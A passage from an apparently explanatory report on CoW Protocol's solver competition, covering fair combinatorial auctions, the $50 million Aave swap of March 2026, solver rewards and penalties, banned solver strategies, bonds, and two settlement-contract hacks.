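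A longer list of sources would narrow this gap, but someone would still have to maintain it, and it would never include private trading firms. *Beyond batch auctions*, another forum post, identifies a more basic weakness: the protocol decides which prices are acceptable, even though solvers have better information about current prices than the protocol uses.

### An auction that produces its own benchmark

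Canidio and Henneke (2024), in *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents*, proposed taking the benchmark from the solvers' own bids. Both work at CoW Protocol, which began adopting the design in summer 2025. The autopilot's step of discarding some bids on groups of orders comes from this design. The best individual bids form a reference, and a bid on a group fails if it would give even one user less than that reference.

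Suppose two users have orders in the same auction, and the highest individual bid for each order would give its user $100. One solver offers to fill both orders together, paying the first user $130 and the second $95. The total of $225 is more than the $200 available from separate bids, but the auction rejects this bid because the second user would receive less than the individual bid offers. Another solver offers $115 and $108. Both users would gain, so this bid passes and wins with a total of $223.

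The filter has cost the two users $2 between them. Accepting the first bid and transferring some of the first user's gain to the second would be better, but the users want different tokens, and the cost of exchanging one for the other depends on the solver. Because a rejected bid earns nothing, a solver has good reason to divide the gains more evenly before it bids, perhaps by offering 120 and 105. But it must submit all its bids at once, so it has to guess what the reference will be.

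With this method, the reference can include prices that the fixed list of sources would miss, because a solver's individual bid can draw on private stock or a complicated route. In the cbBTC trade, a bid of 29.67 on that order alone would have disqualified the batch automatically, with no certificate or vote.

### Who can move the reference?

Because the reference comes from bids, solvers can influence it. Whether this helps or harms users depends on which bid sets it.

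In a first-price auction, the winner pays what it bid, so the reference is the highest individual bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the next-best bid, so that bid is the reference. If the individual bids on the second user's order are 100 and 90, the batched bid that pays this user 95 fails against the first-price reference of 100 but passes against the second-price reference of 90.

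Canidio and Henneke show that the second-price version can fail completely. Suppose two solvers both bid zero on every individual order. The reference is then zero, and any batch passes. If one solver raises its individual bid to 100, the second-best bid is still zero, so the reference doesn't change. Neither solver can protect the user alone, and neither gains by trying. The auction then gives users no more protection than an ordinary batch auction, which has no filter.

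With a first-price reference, one solver can raise the reference by itself, and it has a selfish incentive to do so because a high individual bid can disqualify a rival's batch. Canidio and Henneke's model has two orders and two solvers, and each solver is better at one of the orders. For example, each solver might obtain 120 for its stronger order and 100 for its weaker one, and filling both together might increase each amount by 10 per cent.

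If the protocol auctions the orders separately, each solver can win its stronger order by paying 100, because its rival can't afford to pay more. Each user gets 100. In the first-price version of the fair auction, the rival could also offer a batch that pays 110 for its weaker order (100 plus 10 per cent). To disqualify that batch, each solver raises its individual bid on its stronger order to 110, so each user gets 110 even though the solvers fill the orders separately.

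An ordinary batch auction would pay the two users more than 220 in total, since both solvers would have to compete for both orders. But the winner could divide that total however it liked, and one user could get less than 100. The first-price filter protects each user but lowers the total. This reduction shrinks as the savings from batching grow, because a batch with large savings can more easily make everyone better off.

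Canidio and Henneke also considered revealing the individual bids before solvers submit their batches, so that nobody would have to guess the reference. In their model, this removes the protection. A solver's individual bids would show its rivals how strong it was, so every solver submits uninformative ones and the auction again behaves like an ordinary batch auction.

CoW Protocol uses a first-price reference. It also pays each winning solver a reward based on how much the solver adds to the auction's total surplus, and this can give a solver a reason to push the reference down. The forum post *Combinatorial Auctions* gives an example with three orders and three solvers. The surpluses on offer, in dollars, include these:

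| Bid | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest individual bids | 11 (solver 3) | 19 (solver 1) | 11 (solver 3) |
| Solver 1's batch | 10 | 25 | – |
| Solver 2's batch | – | 19 | 11 |

Solver 1's batch fails because it offers 10 on order A, where solver 3 has bid 11. The best remaining combination gives order A to solver 3 and the other two orders to solver 2, for a total of 41. Without solver 3's bids, the total would be 39, because solver 1 would fill order A for 9. Solver 3's reward is the difference, 2.

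Now suppose solver 3 lowers its bid on order A to 10. Solver 1's batch then passes the filter and wins orders A and B, while solver 3 wins order C. The total rises to 46. Without solver 3's bids, the total would still be 39, so solver 3's reward rises from 2 to 7. The user with order B gains 6 and the user with order A loses 1, the kind of transfer the filter is supposed to prevent.

This doesn't seem to be a serious problem now. The trick never works in batches of two orders or fewer, which made up about 85 per cent of the total when the post appeared. With more orders, solver 3 would need to predict its rivals' bids fairly well. The incentive could matter more if batches grow.

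### What the filter changed

In *CIP-67*, Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues (2025) argued for the new auction partly on the ground that enforcing benchmarks took a lot of work and gave the core team a central role. They tested the design by replaying about 35,500 auctions from late February and early March 2025. In the replay, the share of orders filled the first time a solver proposed a solution rose from 69 to 92 per cent, largely because several solvers could win parts of the same auction. The total score rose by about 1 per cent.

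That small rise is consistent with the lower totals in Canidio and Henneke's model. The old auction had only one winner, so it rejected many good bids that the new one could accept. The replay also used bids that solvers had made under the old rules, so it couldn't measure how they would bid differently with a filter in place.

A solver worried that the filter would reject a good batch because one order in it could do very slightly better alone, and asked for a tolerance of 0.0005 ETH. A sceptical respondent replied that if order 1 is cheap to fill and order 2 is expensive, a batch that splits the cost evenly makes the first user pay part of the second user's cost, so the filter should reject it. The respondent added that the solver can always submit separate bids as well.

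The same discussion revealed a gap in the protection when two users want to trade with each other and no solver can fill either order alone. Without individual bids there is no reference, so the auction treats any division of the gains between the two users as fair. More generally, the reference is only as good as the individual bids. If only one solver bids on an order, its bid is the reference, however poor, and Chitra and colleagues' model predicts that the cost of taking part will keep many potential solvers away.

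Angelidakis and colleagues expected the filter to make the older benchmark "almost obsolete", but CoW DAO has kept both. The fixed list of sources still provides some protection when few solvers bid, because a certificate needs only one better public route, even if no solver offered it during the auction.

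## How did an order filled as signed lose $50 million?

On 12 March 2026, a user of Aave, a large lending service on Ethereum, exchanged tokens worth $50.4 million for tokens worth about $36,000. The trade went through CoW Protocol, and the user received slightly more than the minimum set in the order they had signed.

The user had lent out USDT, a dollar token like USDC, and held a deposit receipt that earned interest. They wanted the same kind of receipt for AAVE, the token whose holders vote on how Aave is run. *How Three Infrastructure Failures Turned a $50M Collateral Swap into $36K* (Antoine, 2026) gives the market price of AAVE as about $111. At that price, $50.4 million was worth about 454,000 AAVE, but the user got 327. Those 454,000 tokens would have been roughly 3 per cent of all the AAVE in existence, far more than anyone could have bought at once near that price.

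### Where the signed minimum came from

Three solvers answered the user's request for a price. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026), the best quotes would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million, already a loss of about 90 per cent. But the simulation that CoW Protocol uses to verify quotes had a fixed ceiling of 12 million gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures a transaction's computation. The better quotes exceeded this ceiling, which CoW DAO later called "legacy code", and failed verification. That left only an offer of about 329 AAVE from a solver that CoW DAO calls Solver A.

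A higher gas ceiling would not have made the best quote usable. Its route needed around 20 million gas, according to Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster*, but Ethereum now caps each transaction at about 16.78 million (Wahrstätter, 2025, *Fusaka Update*). No solver could have executed that route in one transaction. It is unclear whether the other rejected quote would have fitted under the cap.

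Aave's interface then subtracted a slippage tolerance of 1.21 per cent. Grabina (2026), an Aave engineer, explained that the interface calculates this figure from the size of the order and the volatility of the two tokens. The result was

329 × (1 − 0.0121) ≈ 325 AAVE

which is very close to the 324.94 AAVE that the user signed. Grabina gave the original quote as less than 140 AAVE, but subtracting a tolerance from 140 can't produce a minimum of 324.94, so CoW DAO's figure of 329 is more plausible.

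Before the user signed, the interface warned of "High price impact (99.9%)". Price impact is how much a trade worsens its own price by using up the tokens on offer. The user ticked a box on their phone to accept the warning.

### Three auctions and one very small pool

The order was fill-or-kill, so a solver had to exchange all of the USDT or none of it. A solver that CoW DAO calls Solver E found a much better route than Solver A's and won an auction, but no transaction appeared on the blockchain. The same thing happened when it won a second auction, and it then stopped bidding. Solver B, whose bids had worsened with each auction, won the last one by default.

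CoW DAO found no failed transactions from Solver E and concluded that the solver had never submitted any transactions. The gas cap might explain the lack of recorded failures, because Ethereum's computers refuse an oversized transaction without recording a failure, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, the auction software could not detect that the same winner kept failing to deliver.

Solver B's route began by redeeming the deposit for 50.43 million USDT and selling it on Uniswap for 17,957.81 WETH. Coin Metrics' *A $50M DEX Swap With a $36K Outcome* values that WETH at $38.2 million, so the trade had lost about $12 million before the worst step. The solver then put all the WETH into a pool on SushiSwap, another automated market maker. According to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, the pool held 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE, together worth about $74,000.

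This kind of pool sets its price by keeping the product of its two balances constant. Ignoring the trading fee:

- product before the trade: 17.65 × 331.63 ≈ 5,853
- AAVE left after the trade: 5,853 / (17.65 + 17,957.81) ≈ 0.33
- AAVE paid out: 331.63 − 0.33 = 331.3

The first 17.65 WETH, worth about $37,500, would have bought half the AAVE in the pool, and the other 17,940 WETH bought nearly all of the rest. A pool like this has no maximum trade size, because it can always pay out a little more of what it has left.

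The user received 327.24 AAVE, 2.30 (0.7 per cent) more than the signed minimum, so the settlement contract accepted the trade.

### Who got the money

The SushiSwap pool now held nearly 18,000 WETH and almost no AAVE, so it would pay far more than the market price for AAVE. Coin Metrics traced a trading bot that bought 128.57 AAVE, worth about $14,000, from a different market maker and sold them to the pool for about 17,912 WETH. The bot's operator kept 4,824 WETH, or about $10 million. Another 13,087 WETH, about $30 million, went to Titan Builder, a firm that assembles transactions into blocks and can sell the position immediately after a valuable trade.

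Antoine estimates that Titan received $34.8 million, including other payments in the same block, and passed $1.2 million of it to the Lido validator that proposed the block. According to Rekt, another $3.5 million went to people who had supplied tokens to the pools involved.

The bot took advantage of the bad price but didn't cause it, and the user would have lost about as much without the bot. Several reports, including Coin Metrics', describe the bot's trades as a sandwich, which requires one trade before the user's and another after it. Rekt disagrees and has the better evidence: nobody had touched the SushiSwap pool before the user's trade reached it, and the bot's transaction came next in the block. Coin Metrics' own account also puts all of the bot's trades in a single transaction, so they couldn't have come both before and after the user's.

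CoW DAO also suspects that someone leaked the trade. The solver sent the transaction through a private channel, which should have kept it out of the public list of pending transactions. But Etherscan, a website for viewing Ethereum's records, gave it a label that normally appears only on transactions that have been on that list. A leak could help explain how the bot reacted within the same block, but not why the user received 327 AAVE. CoW DAO promised protection from front-running and sandwich attacks when it announced its partnership with Aave, and according to Rekt's account of the block, neither kind of attack occurred.

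### Two explanations of the same loss

Aave and CoW DAO each published a post-mortem two days after the trade. yyctrader, in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*, quotes Aave's main explanation, "the routing of a large trade through a market with poor liquidity". Aave stressed that the quote was already 99.9 per cent below market value, that the interface had displayed a warning about this, and that, according to its records, the user had accepted the warning. CoW DAO wrote that "technically correct is not the ceiling we should be building toward" and described a chain of failures, most of them in its own system: the gas ceiling, Solver E's missing transactions and the possible leak.

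Both explanations are valid, but they account for very different shares of the loss. Even at the best quotes, the user would have lost about $45 million because the order was too big for the market. The failures at CoW Protocol reduced what the user received from a possible $5 million to $6 million to just $36,000, so they cost the user at most $6 million, and perhaps much less if none of the better routes could have executed. Aave was right about the larger part of the loss, though CoW DAO's report was more candid.

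In its explanation, Aave said little about why its interface offered the order at all. Until December 2025, according to Marc Zeller, the interface used a different trading service and refused trades with more than about 30 per cent slippage. Zeller was not a neutral witness, because his organisation had recently announced that it was leaving Aave after a dispute over fees and control. But Rekt also reports that LlamaSwap, a free trading tool, refused the same trade when its founder tried it. Rekt found no evidence that Aave had dropped the old limit deliberately.

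Aave and CoW Protocol both said early on that nothing had malfunctioned. Kulechov (2026), Aave's founder, wrote that CoW Swap's routers had "functioned as intended". CoW Protocol, quoted by CryptoSlate, said the trade had executed "according to the parameters of the signed order". The trade did follow those parameters, but the parameters themselves were the problem, which is why the case matters for outcome constraints generally.

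### A constraint made from a quote

Let q be the quoted amount and s the slippage tolerance. The signed minimum m is then

m = q × (1 − s)

The tolerance allows for market movements but does not protect against a bad quote, because any error in q carries over to m in full. Suppose the only quote to pass verification in the sale of 1 ETH had been 2 USDC instead of 2,000. With the same 0.5 per cent tolerance, the user would have signed a minimum of 1.99 USDC. A solver that paid 2 USDC would have passed the check and delivered a surplus.

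Every later safeguard in the AAVE trade, from the auction's scores to the contract's price check, relied on m. Grabina cited the 0.7 per cent surplus, worth about $255 at the market price, as confirmation that the mechanics had worked as intended.

A higher minimum would have protected the user even if everything else had still gone wrong. If the user had signed an order with a minimum of 45,000 AAVE, worth about $5 million, Solver B's bid would have been invalid. With Solver E gone, the order would have expired and the user would have kept the $50.4 million.

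Normally, competition between quotes makes a very low minimum unlikely. But verification had removed two of the three quotes, so the remaining one, from Solver A, in effect set the user's constraint. Nothing in either post-mortem suggests that Solver A quoted low on purpose, but a dishonest quote would have had the same result.

Verification guards against solvers promising prices they can't deliver, as some had done earlier. A CoW DAO proposal listed on Goverland, a site for following DAO votes, would reward a quote only if it had passed simulation and the resulting order had been executed. But the rejected quotes were still useful evidence. Two solvers had quoted well over 100 times as much AAVE as the one whose quote survived. The protocol couldn't safely promise the user those amounts, but it could have treated the gap as a sign that the surviving quote of 329 AAVE was wrong.

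### What the user agreed to

Kulechov argued in defence that the trade could not have gone ahead "without the user explicitly accepting the risk". This defence has some merit. CoW DAO argued that people sometimes have good reason to accept a terrible price, for example to get out of a collapsing token, and software that refuses such trades takes that choice away.

The wording of the box weakens the defence. Antoine reports that it read "I confirm the swap with a potential 100% value loss". "Potential" suggests the loss might not happen, but the quote already showed that the user would lose 99.9 per cent if the trade went exactly as planned. DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* suggests telling the user in dollars that they would receive about $35,000 for $50 million, and making them type a confirmation for very large trades.

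The user was asked in the box whether they accepted this price, but had no way of knowing that other solvers had offered AAVE worth millions. Even a perfectly clear warning about the price would have left that out. Agreeing to a bad deal because you believe it is the only one available is weaker consent than choosing it over a better one.

It is also unclear what the user saw. Ehsan claims, in an article listed in Flashbots' *The MEV Letter*, that Aave's interface displayed an optimistic quote while sending CoW Protocol a materially different order. That is hard to reconcile with the 99.9 per cent warning in Aave's records, but if the claim is right, the user signed an order at a different price from the one they had agreed to. Antoine mentions a theory that the user lost the money deliberately, to turn funds of unclear origin into legitimate-looking trading profits, but calls the evidence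 circumstantial. The user had not contacted either team by the time the post-mortems appeared. No check on the signed order could have distinguished a mistake from a deliberate choice.

### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

Aave's main response was Aave Shield, which blocks any swap with a price impact above 25 per cent unless the user has turned the protection off. It would have stopped this trade and also the quotes worth $5 million to $6 million. Turning it off requires leaving the trade and finding a setting, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than ticking a box. But because the limit is a percentage, a $50.4 million trade with a price impact of 24 per cent would still go through and lose about $12 million. The block is also part of Aave's interface, so it doesn't protect people who reach CoW Protocol through another app.

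A more thorough remedy would put an independent price into the signed order. The interface must already have had one, since it couldn't have calculated a price impact of 99.9 per cent from Solver A's quote alone. It used that price for a warning and left it out of the constraint. Let r be the amount the user would get at the market price, and d the largest discount they are willing to accept. The minimum could then be

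m = the larger of q × (1 − s) and r × (1 − d)

With r = 454,000 AAVE and d = 25 per cent, the user would have signed an order requiring at least 340,500 AAVE. The contract would have rejected Solver B's 327 AAVE, regardless of which app created the order or how many solvers dropped out.

For this to work, r has to be the price of a small trade. CoW Protocol's benchmark price would have been much less useful because it is based on the best public route for the whole order, and even the best routes found for this order lost about 90 per cent.

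Independent prices can be wrong too. Two days before the swap, a misconfigured price feed at Aave undervalued a token called wstETH by about 2.85 per cent, and software wrongly sold off more than $26 million of borrowers' collateral. An error of that size would barely affect the formula above, because it is small compared with the 25 per cent discount. If r were far too low, the minimum would fall back to the one based on the quote, and if r were far too high, the order would not fill. An unfilled order can hurt someone who urgently needs to sell, so users would need a way to override the limit.

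Neither remedy would have got the user their AAVE. Coin Metrics recommends filling large orders by splitting them across several venues and over time, as traders in conventional markets do. A thousand orders of about $50,000 each would give other traders time to bring more AAVE to the pools between purchases. The price could move in the meantime, and buying 3 per cent of all AAVE would probably push it up even if the user bought slowly. Splitting also limits the damage from a faulty quote, provided that each order gets a new one. If one bad quote set the minimum for all thousand orders, the user could lose just as much.

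Coin Metrics also raises the possibility of barring very small pools from large trades. That would have prevented the SushiSwap step, but it restricts the solver's route. A sensible minimum output would have prevented it too, without anyone having to decide which pools are too small.

### What changed afterwards

CoW DAO fixed the gas ceiling within days. Aave first promised to return about $600,000 in fees, then corrected the figure to $110,368 and said it was holding the money for the user. Live Bitcoin News reported that the two teams were also discussing mandatory cooling-off periods for exceptionally large orders.

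In April 2026, CoW DAO began hiding solvers' bids from one another until the auction deadline, and its voters approved rewards for solvers that perform consistently. The rewards might discourage solvers from winning auctions and then failing to settle, as Solver E did, but CoW DAO didn't present either change as a response to the swap. In its March recap, CoW DAO called the swap "a trading incident" and linked to the post-mortem without adding any findings. It didn't report in its April or May recap what became of the investigations into Solver E and the suspected leak.

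## What can solvers do within the constraint, and what restrains them?

A solver that can sell the user's 1 ETH for 2,004 USDC would like to pay the signed minimum of 1,990 and keep the other 14. On CoW Protocol, it may keep whatever its route brings in above its bid. If it bids 2,001 and sells at 2,004, CoW DAO credits it with the extra 3 USDC in the weekly accounts. If it sells for less than it bid, it owes the difference. The rules therefore allow a solver to bid low, and it profits from doing so as long as the bid still wins.

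### How CoW Protocol pays for high bids

To make low bids less attractive, CoW DAO pays winning solvers a reward in its own token, COW. CoW DAO's *Solver rewards* gives the formula:

reward = cap( total score − reference score − missing score )

The total score is the sum of all winning bids in the auction. The reference score is what that sum would have been without this solver's bids. The missing score covers winning bids the solver failed to settle in time, so it is usually zero. Before the cap, a solver therefore earns the amount by which its bids raised the total score.

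Suppose three solvers have routes for selling 1 ETH that would bring in 1,997, 2,001 and 2,004 USDC after transaction costs. If each bids honestly, their scores are 7, 11 and 14 USDC, and the third solver wins. Without it, the total score would have been 11, so its reward before the cap is 14 − 11 = 3 USDC.

This works like a second-price auction. If the third solver bids a score of 12 instead, it keeps 2 USDC from the sale and earns a reward of 1, for the same total of 3. It gains nothing by bidding low, and it might lose to a rival that bids 13.

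But the protocol can't afford to pay 3 USDC on a trade this small. Suppose it charges only the fee of 0.02 per cent that CoW DAO proposed in November 2025, which comes to 0.40 USDC here. On Ethereum, the cap limits the reward to half the fee, or 0.20 USDC, and this changes the solver's best bid:

| Bid, before the fee | Kept from the sale | Total with uncapped reward | Total with capped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
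| 2,004 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 2,001.20 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With the cap, the lower bid earns the solver 2.80 USDC more, all of it at the user's expense. The cap makes the auction work more like a first-price auction, in which a solver does best by bidding just above the runner-up. The solver has to guess the runner-up's bid, and if it guesses too low it earns nothing. When rivals are within 0.20 USDC of each other, the cap has no effect and an honest bid is still best.

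The cap has become tighter for small trades. *CIP-20* (felixhenneke and harisang, 2023) set it at 0.01 ETH, about $20 in the running example, which would not have affected this sale. The November 2025 proposal tied the cap to fees because the fixed cap left solvers underpaid for excellent work on large trades, while on many small trades the reward exceeded the protocol's income. In 2026, *CIP-85* lowered the cap from the whole fee to half of it.

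### What a failed settlement costs

If the third solver wins with a score of 14 and doesn't settle, the formula gives 14 − 11 − 14 = −11, so the solver owes the protocol money. On most Ethereum trades, a second cap limits this penalty to 0.01 per cent of the order's value, up to a maximum of $20. For the sale of 1 ETH, the limit is about $0.20.

Without any penalty, a solver could win every auction with promises it never kept, and orders would go unfilled. *How penalties affect bidding of solvers*, a CoW Protocol forum post from February 2026, works out how a penalty changes the best bid. Suppose a route offers $10 of surplus but settles only nine times in ten, and let r be the runner-up's score. Ignoring both caps, the solver's expected profit from winning is

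0.9 × (10 − r) − 0.1 × r = 9 − r

The solver makes money on average only if r is below 9, so it should bid 9 and keep $1 to cover its failures. Users therefore pay for the penalties through slightly worse prices.

Small penalties have the opposite problem, because they make it cheap to bluff. Suppose the price of ETH is so unstable that there is a one-in-five chance of selling for 4 USDC more before the deadline. A solver that always settles can afford a score of up to 14 + 4/5 = 14.8. A solver that settles only if the price rises, and otherwise pays the $0.20 penalty, can go up to

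14 + 4 − 0.20 × (4/5)/(1/5) = 17.2

It would win the auction and then fail to settle four times out of five. This bluff would have lost money under the flat limit of 0.01 ETH that applied earlier in 2026. CoW DAO based the new limits on estimates of how far prices move before the deadline, so bluffing shouldn't be profitable in a calm market. The $20 maximum is harder to defend, because a solver that won the $50.4 million order for AAVE and never delivered, as Solver E did twice, would now owe at most $20 each time.

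Solvers complain that they also pay for failures they didn't cause. Wraxyn, a solver, counted 568 failures in 5,000 wins and attributed 63 of them to CoW Protocol's standard submission software, which had sent valid solutions too late. The formula also treats the runner-up's score as if the runner-up would certainly have settled. *Thoughts about second price auction in case of reverts* reports that about 10 per cent of auctions failed over two weeks, but 80 per cent failed when another solver had failed on the same auction. In many cases the runner-up would probably have failed too.

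### Paying for reliability and for quotes

The protocol puts the penalties into a weekly pool for consistent solvers, along with any of the 50 per cent share it doesn't pay out as rewards for winning. A solver's share of the pool depends on the surplus it offered on each completed order, multiplied by the fraction of its wins that it settled. With honest bids of 7, 11 and 14 on the sale of 1 ETH, the three solvers would receive 22, 34 and 44 per cent of the credit for that order, so the losing bidders would earn money too. A solver that settled only half its wins would lose half its credit for the week, so bluffing costs more than the penalty alone.

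The first version of this scheme counted only how many completed orders a solver had bid on. *CIP-85* acknowledged that solvers could inflate the count with bids they never intended to carry out, and CoW DAO replaced it at the end of June 2026. The new version still has no way to test a losing bid, so a solver that could predict the winning bid could promise slightly less and collect credit for a route that didn't exist.

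CoW DAO also pays solvers for quotes, from a separate budget of about 10 per cent of the protocol's revenue. Quotes closest to the final price earn the most. This discourages exaggerated quotes, but a quote can accurately predict a terrible price. If the current formula had applied to the AAVE order, Solver A would have received the whole payment. Its quote was the only one to pass verification and was very close to what the user received.

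### Three layers of enforcement

Rewards influence bids, but some profitable strategies would remain harmful under any formula CoW DAO has tried. When fleupold (2022), in *CIP-7*, proposed letting outside companies run solvers, the contract already protected users' funds and limit prices, while important rules of the competition depended on software and people. The current division of work is similar:

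| Enforced by | Main rules | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | The limit price; only approved solvers may settle | During settlement | The transaction fails |
| CoW Protocol's software | Scores; equal prices within a bid for orders trading the same tokens in the same direction; settlement as promised in the bid | Before and after settlement | The bid is invalid, or the solver loses access until someone investigates |
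| CoW DAO's voters | The benchmark price and the bans on harmful conduct | Afterwards | A refund, a penalty or the loss of a bond |

Only the first layer prevents a bad settlement with certainty, because the software can check what the winner delivered only after the trade.

CoW DAO expanded its page of competition rules in December 2025, mainly to describe what the software already enforced. fhenneke (2025), who made the update, wrote that the rules against moving surplus and overbidding "do not make much sense anymore". Only the DAO's voters could remove those two rules, and they were still on the page in September 2026.

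### What CoW DAO forbids

Most of the bans date from July 2022, about three months after the vote on outside solvers. *CIP-11*, by marco, harisang and colleagues, was meant to fix weaknesses in the existing rules and prevent attacks that hadn't yet happened. Each ban covers a way for a solver to raise its score or profit while every user still gets at least their limit price.

The ban covers using a fake token to inflate a solver's score. A solver could create a token, place an order for it with a tiny minimum, and fill the order with a million units. If the auction gave the token any value, the surplus would look enormous, and the solver could beat rivals that offered real users more. The ban also covers trading real tokens with oneself, which could earn a solver rewards because in early 2022 the protocol paid 100 COW for every batch a solver settled.

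Moving surplus from one user to another can be just as hard to see in the total. Suppose the user selling 1 ETH for at least 1,990 USDC trades directly with a buyer willing to pay up to 2,012. Their combined surplus is 22 USDC at any price in that range, but a price of 1,990 gives all of it to the buyer and 2,012 gives all of it to the seller. A solver that owns one of the orders would naturally favour that side. Before 2023, rewards also depended on which orders a solver included, so it could use one user's surplus to meet another order's limit price and get paid for both.

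The benchmark price limits how unfairly a solver can divide the gains. marco and colleagues also proposed an automatic test for surplus moved between orders. The test had no clear answer in some cases, according to *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs*, so the core team applied it after settlement instead. During the investigation that followed the 2025 cbBTC trade, the solver quickly repaid several other users the full amount it had moved. Since then, the auction's filter has blocked most trades of this kind in advance.

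Solvers can also misuse the settlement contract's buffers, the tokens it accumulates because users pay fees in whatever token they are selling. Solvers may use the buffers to fill small trades without going to a market maker, which saves transaction costs. But suppose the market price of ETH is 2,000 USDC, and a solver pays a user 2,010 USDC from the buffers for 1 ETH, which it leaves there. The user gets a better price and the solver gets a higher score, but the protocol loses 10 USDC. The weekly accounts now charge solvers for such losses. This works less well when a solver leaves behind a token with no reliable price, so the rules discourage systematic trading of unsafe tokens against the buffers.

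### The argument over overbidding

Overbidding, or "pennying", means promising more than the route will bring in. The ban on it was more controversial because overbidding benefited users. *"Pennying" as a strategy to win more auctions* (harisang, 2022) gives an example in which a solver finds a buyer for 1 ETH at 1,510 USDC but bids 1,515. The user receives 1,515 USDC, and the solver owes the missing 5 USDC in the weekly accounts. At the time, winning paid a fixed reward of 85 COW, worth about $10, so the solver still made about $5.

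harisang and marco (2022), in *CIP-13*, argued that this led to a race to the bottom. Solvers were spending their rewards on winning easy auctions when the DAO wanted them to spend the money on finding better routes, and a rich solver could take losses until its rivals gave up. The DAO's voters approved a ban in September 2022. It gives a suspected solver an explanation of the problem and a week to fix it before any vote on a penalty.

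Some participants in the discussion thought the reward was the real problem. One examined about 1,000 auctions with at least five bids and found that the runner-up was within $5 of the winner in 81 per cent of them, so a few dollars of overbidding could decide who received the $10. Someone replying from the protocol's side largely agreed, but said that fixing the reward would take months and a ban could help immediately. *CIP-20* introduced the second-price rule five months later.

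The critics were right about the cause, and the ban has also been hard to enforce. *Measuring and banning overbidding*, a 2023 proposal, tested whether a solver's average score was higher than surplus plus fees minus transaction costs. Six solvers failed the test over two weeks in August, but some might have misjudged their costs. In February 2026, the post on penalties reported that solvers still seemed to overbid regularly and cover the losses with rewards.

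### Skipping the user's extra steps

Hooks, the extra actions a user can attach to an order, cost the solver money to run. If a hook called for a deposit after the sale, a solver that skipped it could bid slightly more or keep the saving, and the sale would still meet its limit price. CoW DAO's older rules mentioned skipping hooks only as an example of malicious behaviour that voters could punish. The December 2025 update added the precise requirements that the software was already checking.

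The solver must run any pre-trade hooks before it takes the user's tokens, and any post-trade hooks after it has paid the user. It must call the contract the user named, with the data the user supplied and at least as much gas as the user specified. Without the gas requirement, a solver could technically attempt a hook but give it too little gas to finish. A solver that breaks these rules can lose access immediately.

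### Bonds and the threat of exclusion

Before April 2022, only Gnosis, the trusted company from which CoW Protocol grew, could run solvers. *CIP-7* required outsiders to post a bond worth about $1 million, made up of $500,000 in a dollar token that earns interest and 1.5 million COW. fleupold worried that a malicious solver could steal the contract's stock of tokens, or keep the surplus owed to users until somebody noticed.

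One bond can cover several solvers. If CoW DAO suspects one of them, it can suspend them all while its voters decide on a penalty. Critics pointed out that few independent developers have $1 million for a bond, so CoW DAO set up its own pool and vouches for solvers it has vetted. It normally keeps 15 per cent of their COW rewards in return. A solver in this pool that wants full control over its transactions can apply to post a reduced bond, starting at $50,000 and 500,000 COW and doubling over the following year.

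The bond is large compared with the surplus on an ordinary trade, but not with the surplus on the largest trades, so the signed minimum still determines how much a solver can steal. Suppose a solver with control over its transactions had won the AAVE order by promising 45,000 AAVE, worth about $5 million, and then delivered 325. The contract would have accepted the trade because 325 was just above the signed minimum. The software could have barred the solver afterwards, but a $1 million bond would have covered only about a fifth of the user's loss.

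### Two solvers that lost the protocol's money

CoW DAO has slashed its pool after two hacks. In both, thieves exploited a solver's mistake to take money from the settlement contract, and CoW DAO found no malicious intent by the solver.

CoW DAO approved the first solver, Barter, on 27 January 2023. Barter then gave one of its own contracts permission to move the settlement contract's tokens. That contract would carry out any instruction from anyone, so Barter replaced it with a safer one but forgot to cancel the old permission. On 7 February, a hacker used that permission to take $166,183, a week's worth of fees. CoW DAO barred Barter the same day, and Barter sent 166,300 USDC to the pool a few hours after the hack. Anna (2023), in *CIP-22*, called the mistake gross negligence but proposed letting Barter return once the accounts were settled. The vote was almost unanimous.

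In November 2024, the solver GlueX gave a similar permission to a new contract that had a bug. Trading bots took $76,783 in 67 transactions, most of it in the first five minutes. According to *CIP-55*, CoW DAO noticed the attack within a minute and needed 38 minutes to recover. GlueX repaid the money the next day and later regained access. The proposal described slashing the pool as a procedural step.

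A bond could not have deterred these thieves, because none of them had posted one. A bond might have made Barter and GlueX more careful, but the money in the pool wasn't theirs. CoW DAO had helped fund the pool, so if the solvers had refused to pay, slashing it would have moved some of the DAO's own money from one account to another. The DAO recovered its losses because both solvers chose to repay, probably in part to keep working there.

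Reducing the amount at risk would help more against hacks. After the GlueX attack, Filius (2024) suggested in *Settlement Contract Buffers* that the contract hold no more than $5,000. Others objected that moving fees out often enough to stay under that limit would raise the cost of every trade, and that solvers use the contract's balance to save money. CoW DAO did switch to withdrawing fees every day. One participant also described plans to give each solver its own settlement contract in a later version.

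### What would deter a dishonest solver?

Suppose a solver can take an amount s from users or the protocol, with a probability q of getting caught. If it then has to pay k times what it took, its expected gain is

s − q × k × s = s × (1 − qk)

When k is 1, the solver only returns what it took, so cheating pays on average unless CoW DAO catches every case. Refunds under the benchmark rule work this way, and so did the repayments for moved surplus in 2025. A commenter on *CIP-11* warned in 2022 that a fine equal to the amount stolen would be too small, and another participant suggested charging double. Doubling the payment would make cheating unprofitable if CoW DAO caught more than half of all cases. *CIP-55* raised the possibility of slashing more than the damage in future cases, but didn't do so for GlueX.

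For an established solver, losing access is probably a bigger threat than any of these payments. *CIP-85* estimated that its rules would have paid solvers on Ethereum 1,049 ETH over the 12 weeks to late February 2026. Blockworks put Barter's share among CoW Protocol's solvers at 28.2 per cent in 2025, two years after the hack. A solver that earned the same share of the estimated rewards would have received about 296 ETH, or roughly $600,000 before costs. At that rate, 20 weeks of exclusion would cost it as much as a full bond. A new solver in CoW DAO's pool has much less to lose because it may have no bond of its own and little future income, so CoW DAO has to rely mainly on vetting it well.

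## Does competition between solvers protect the user?

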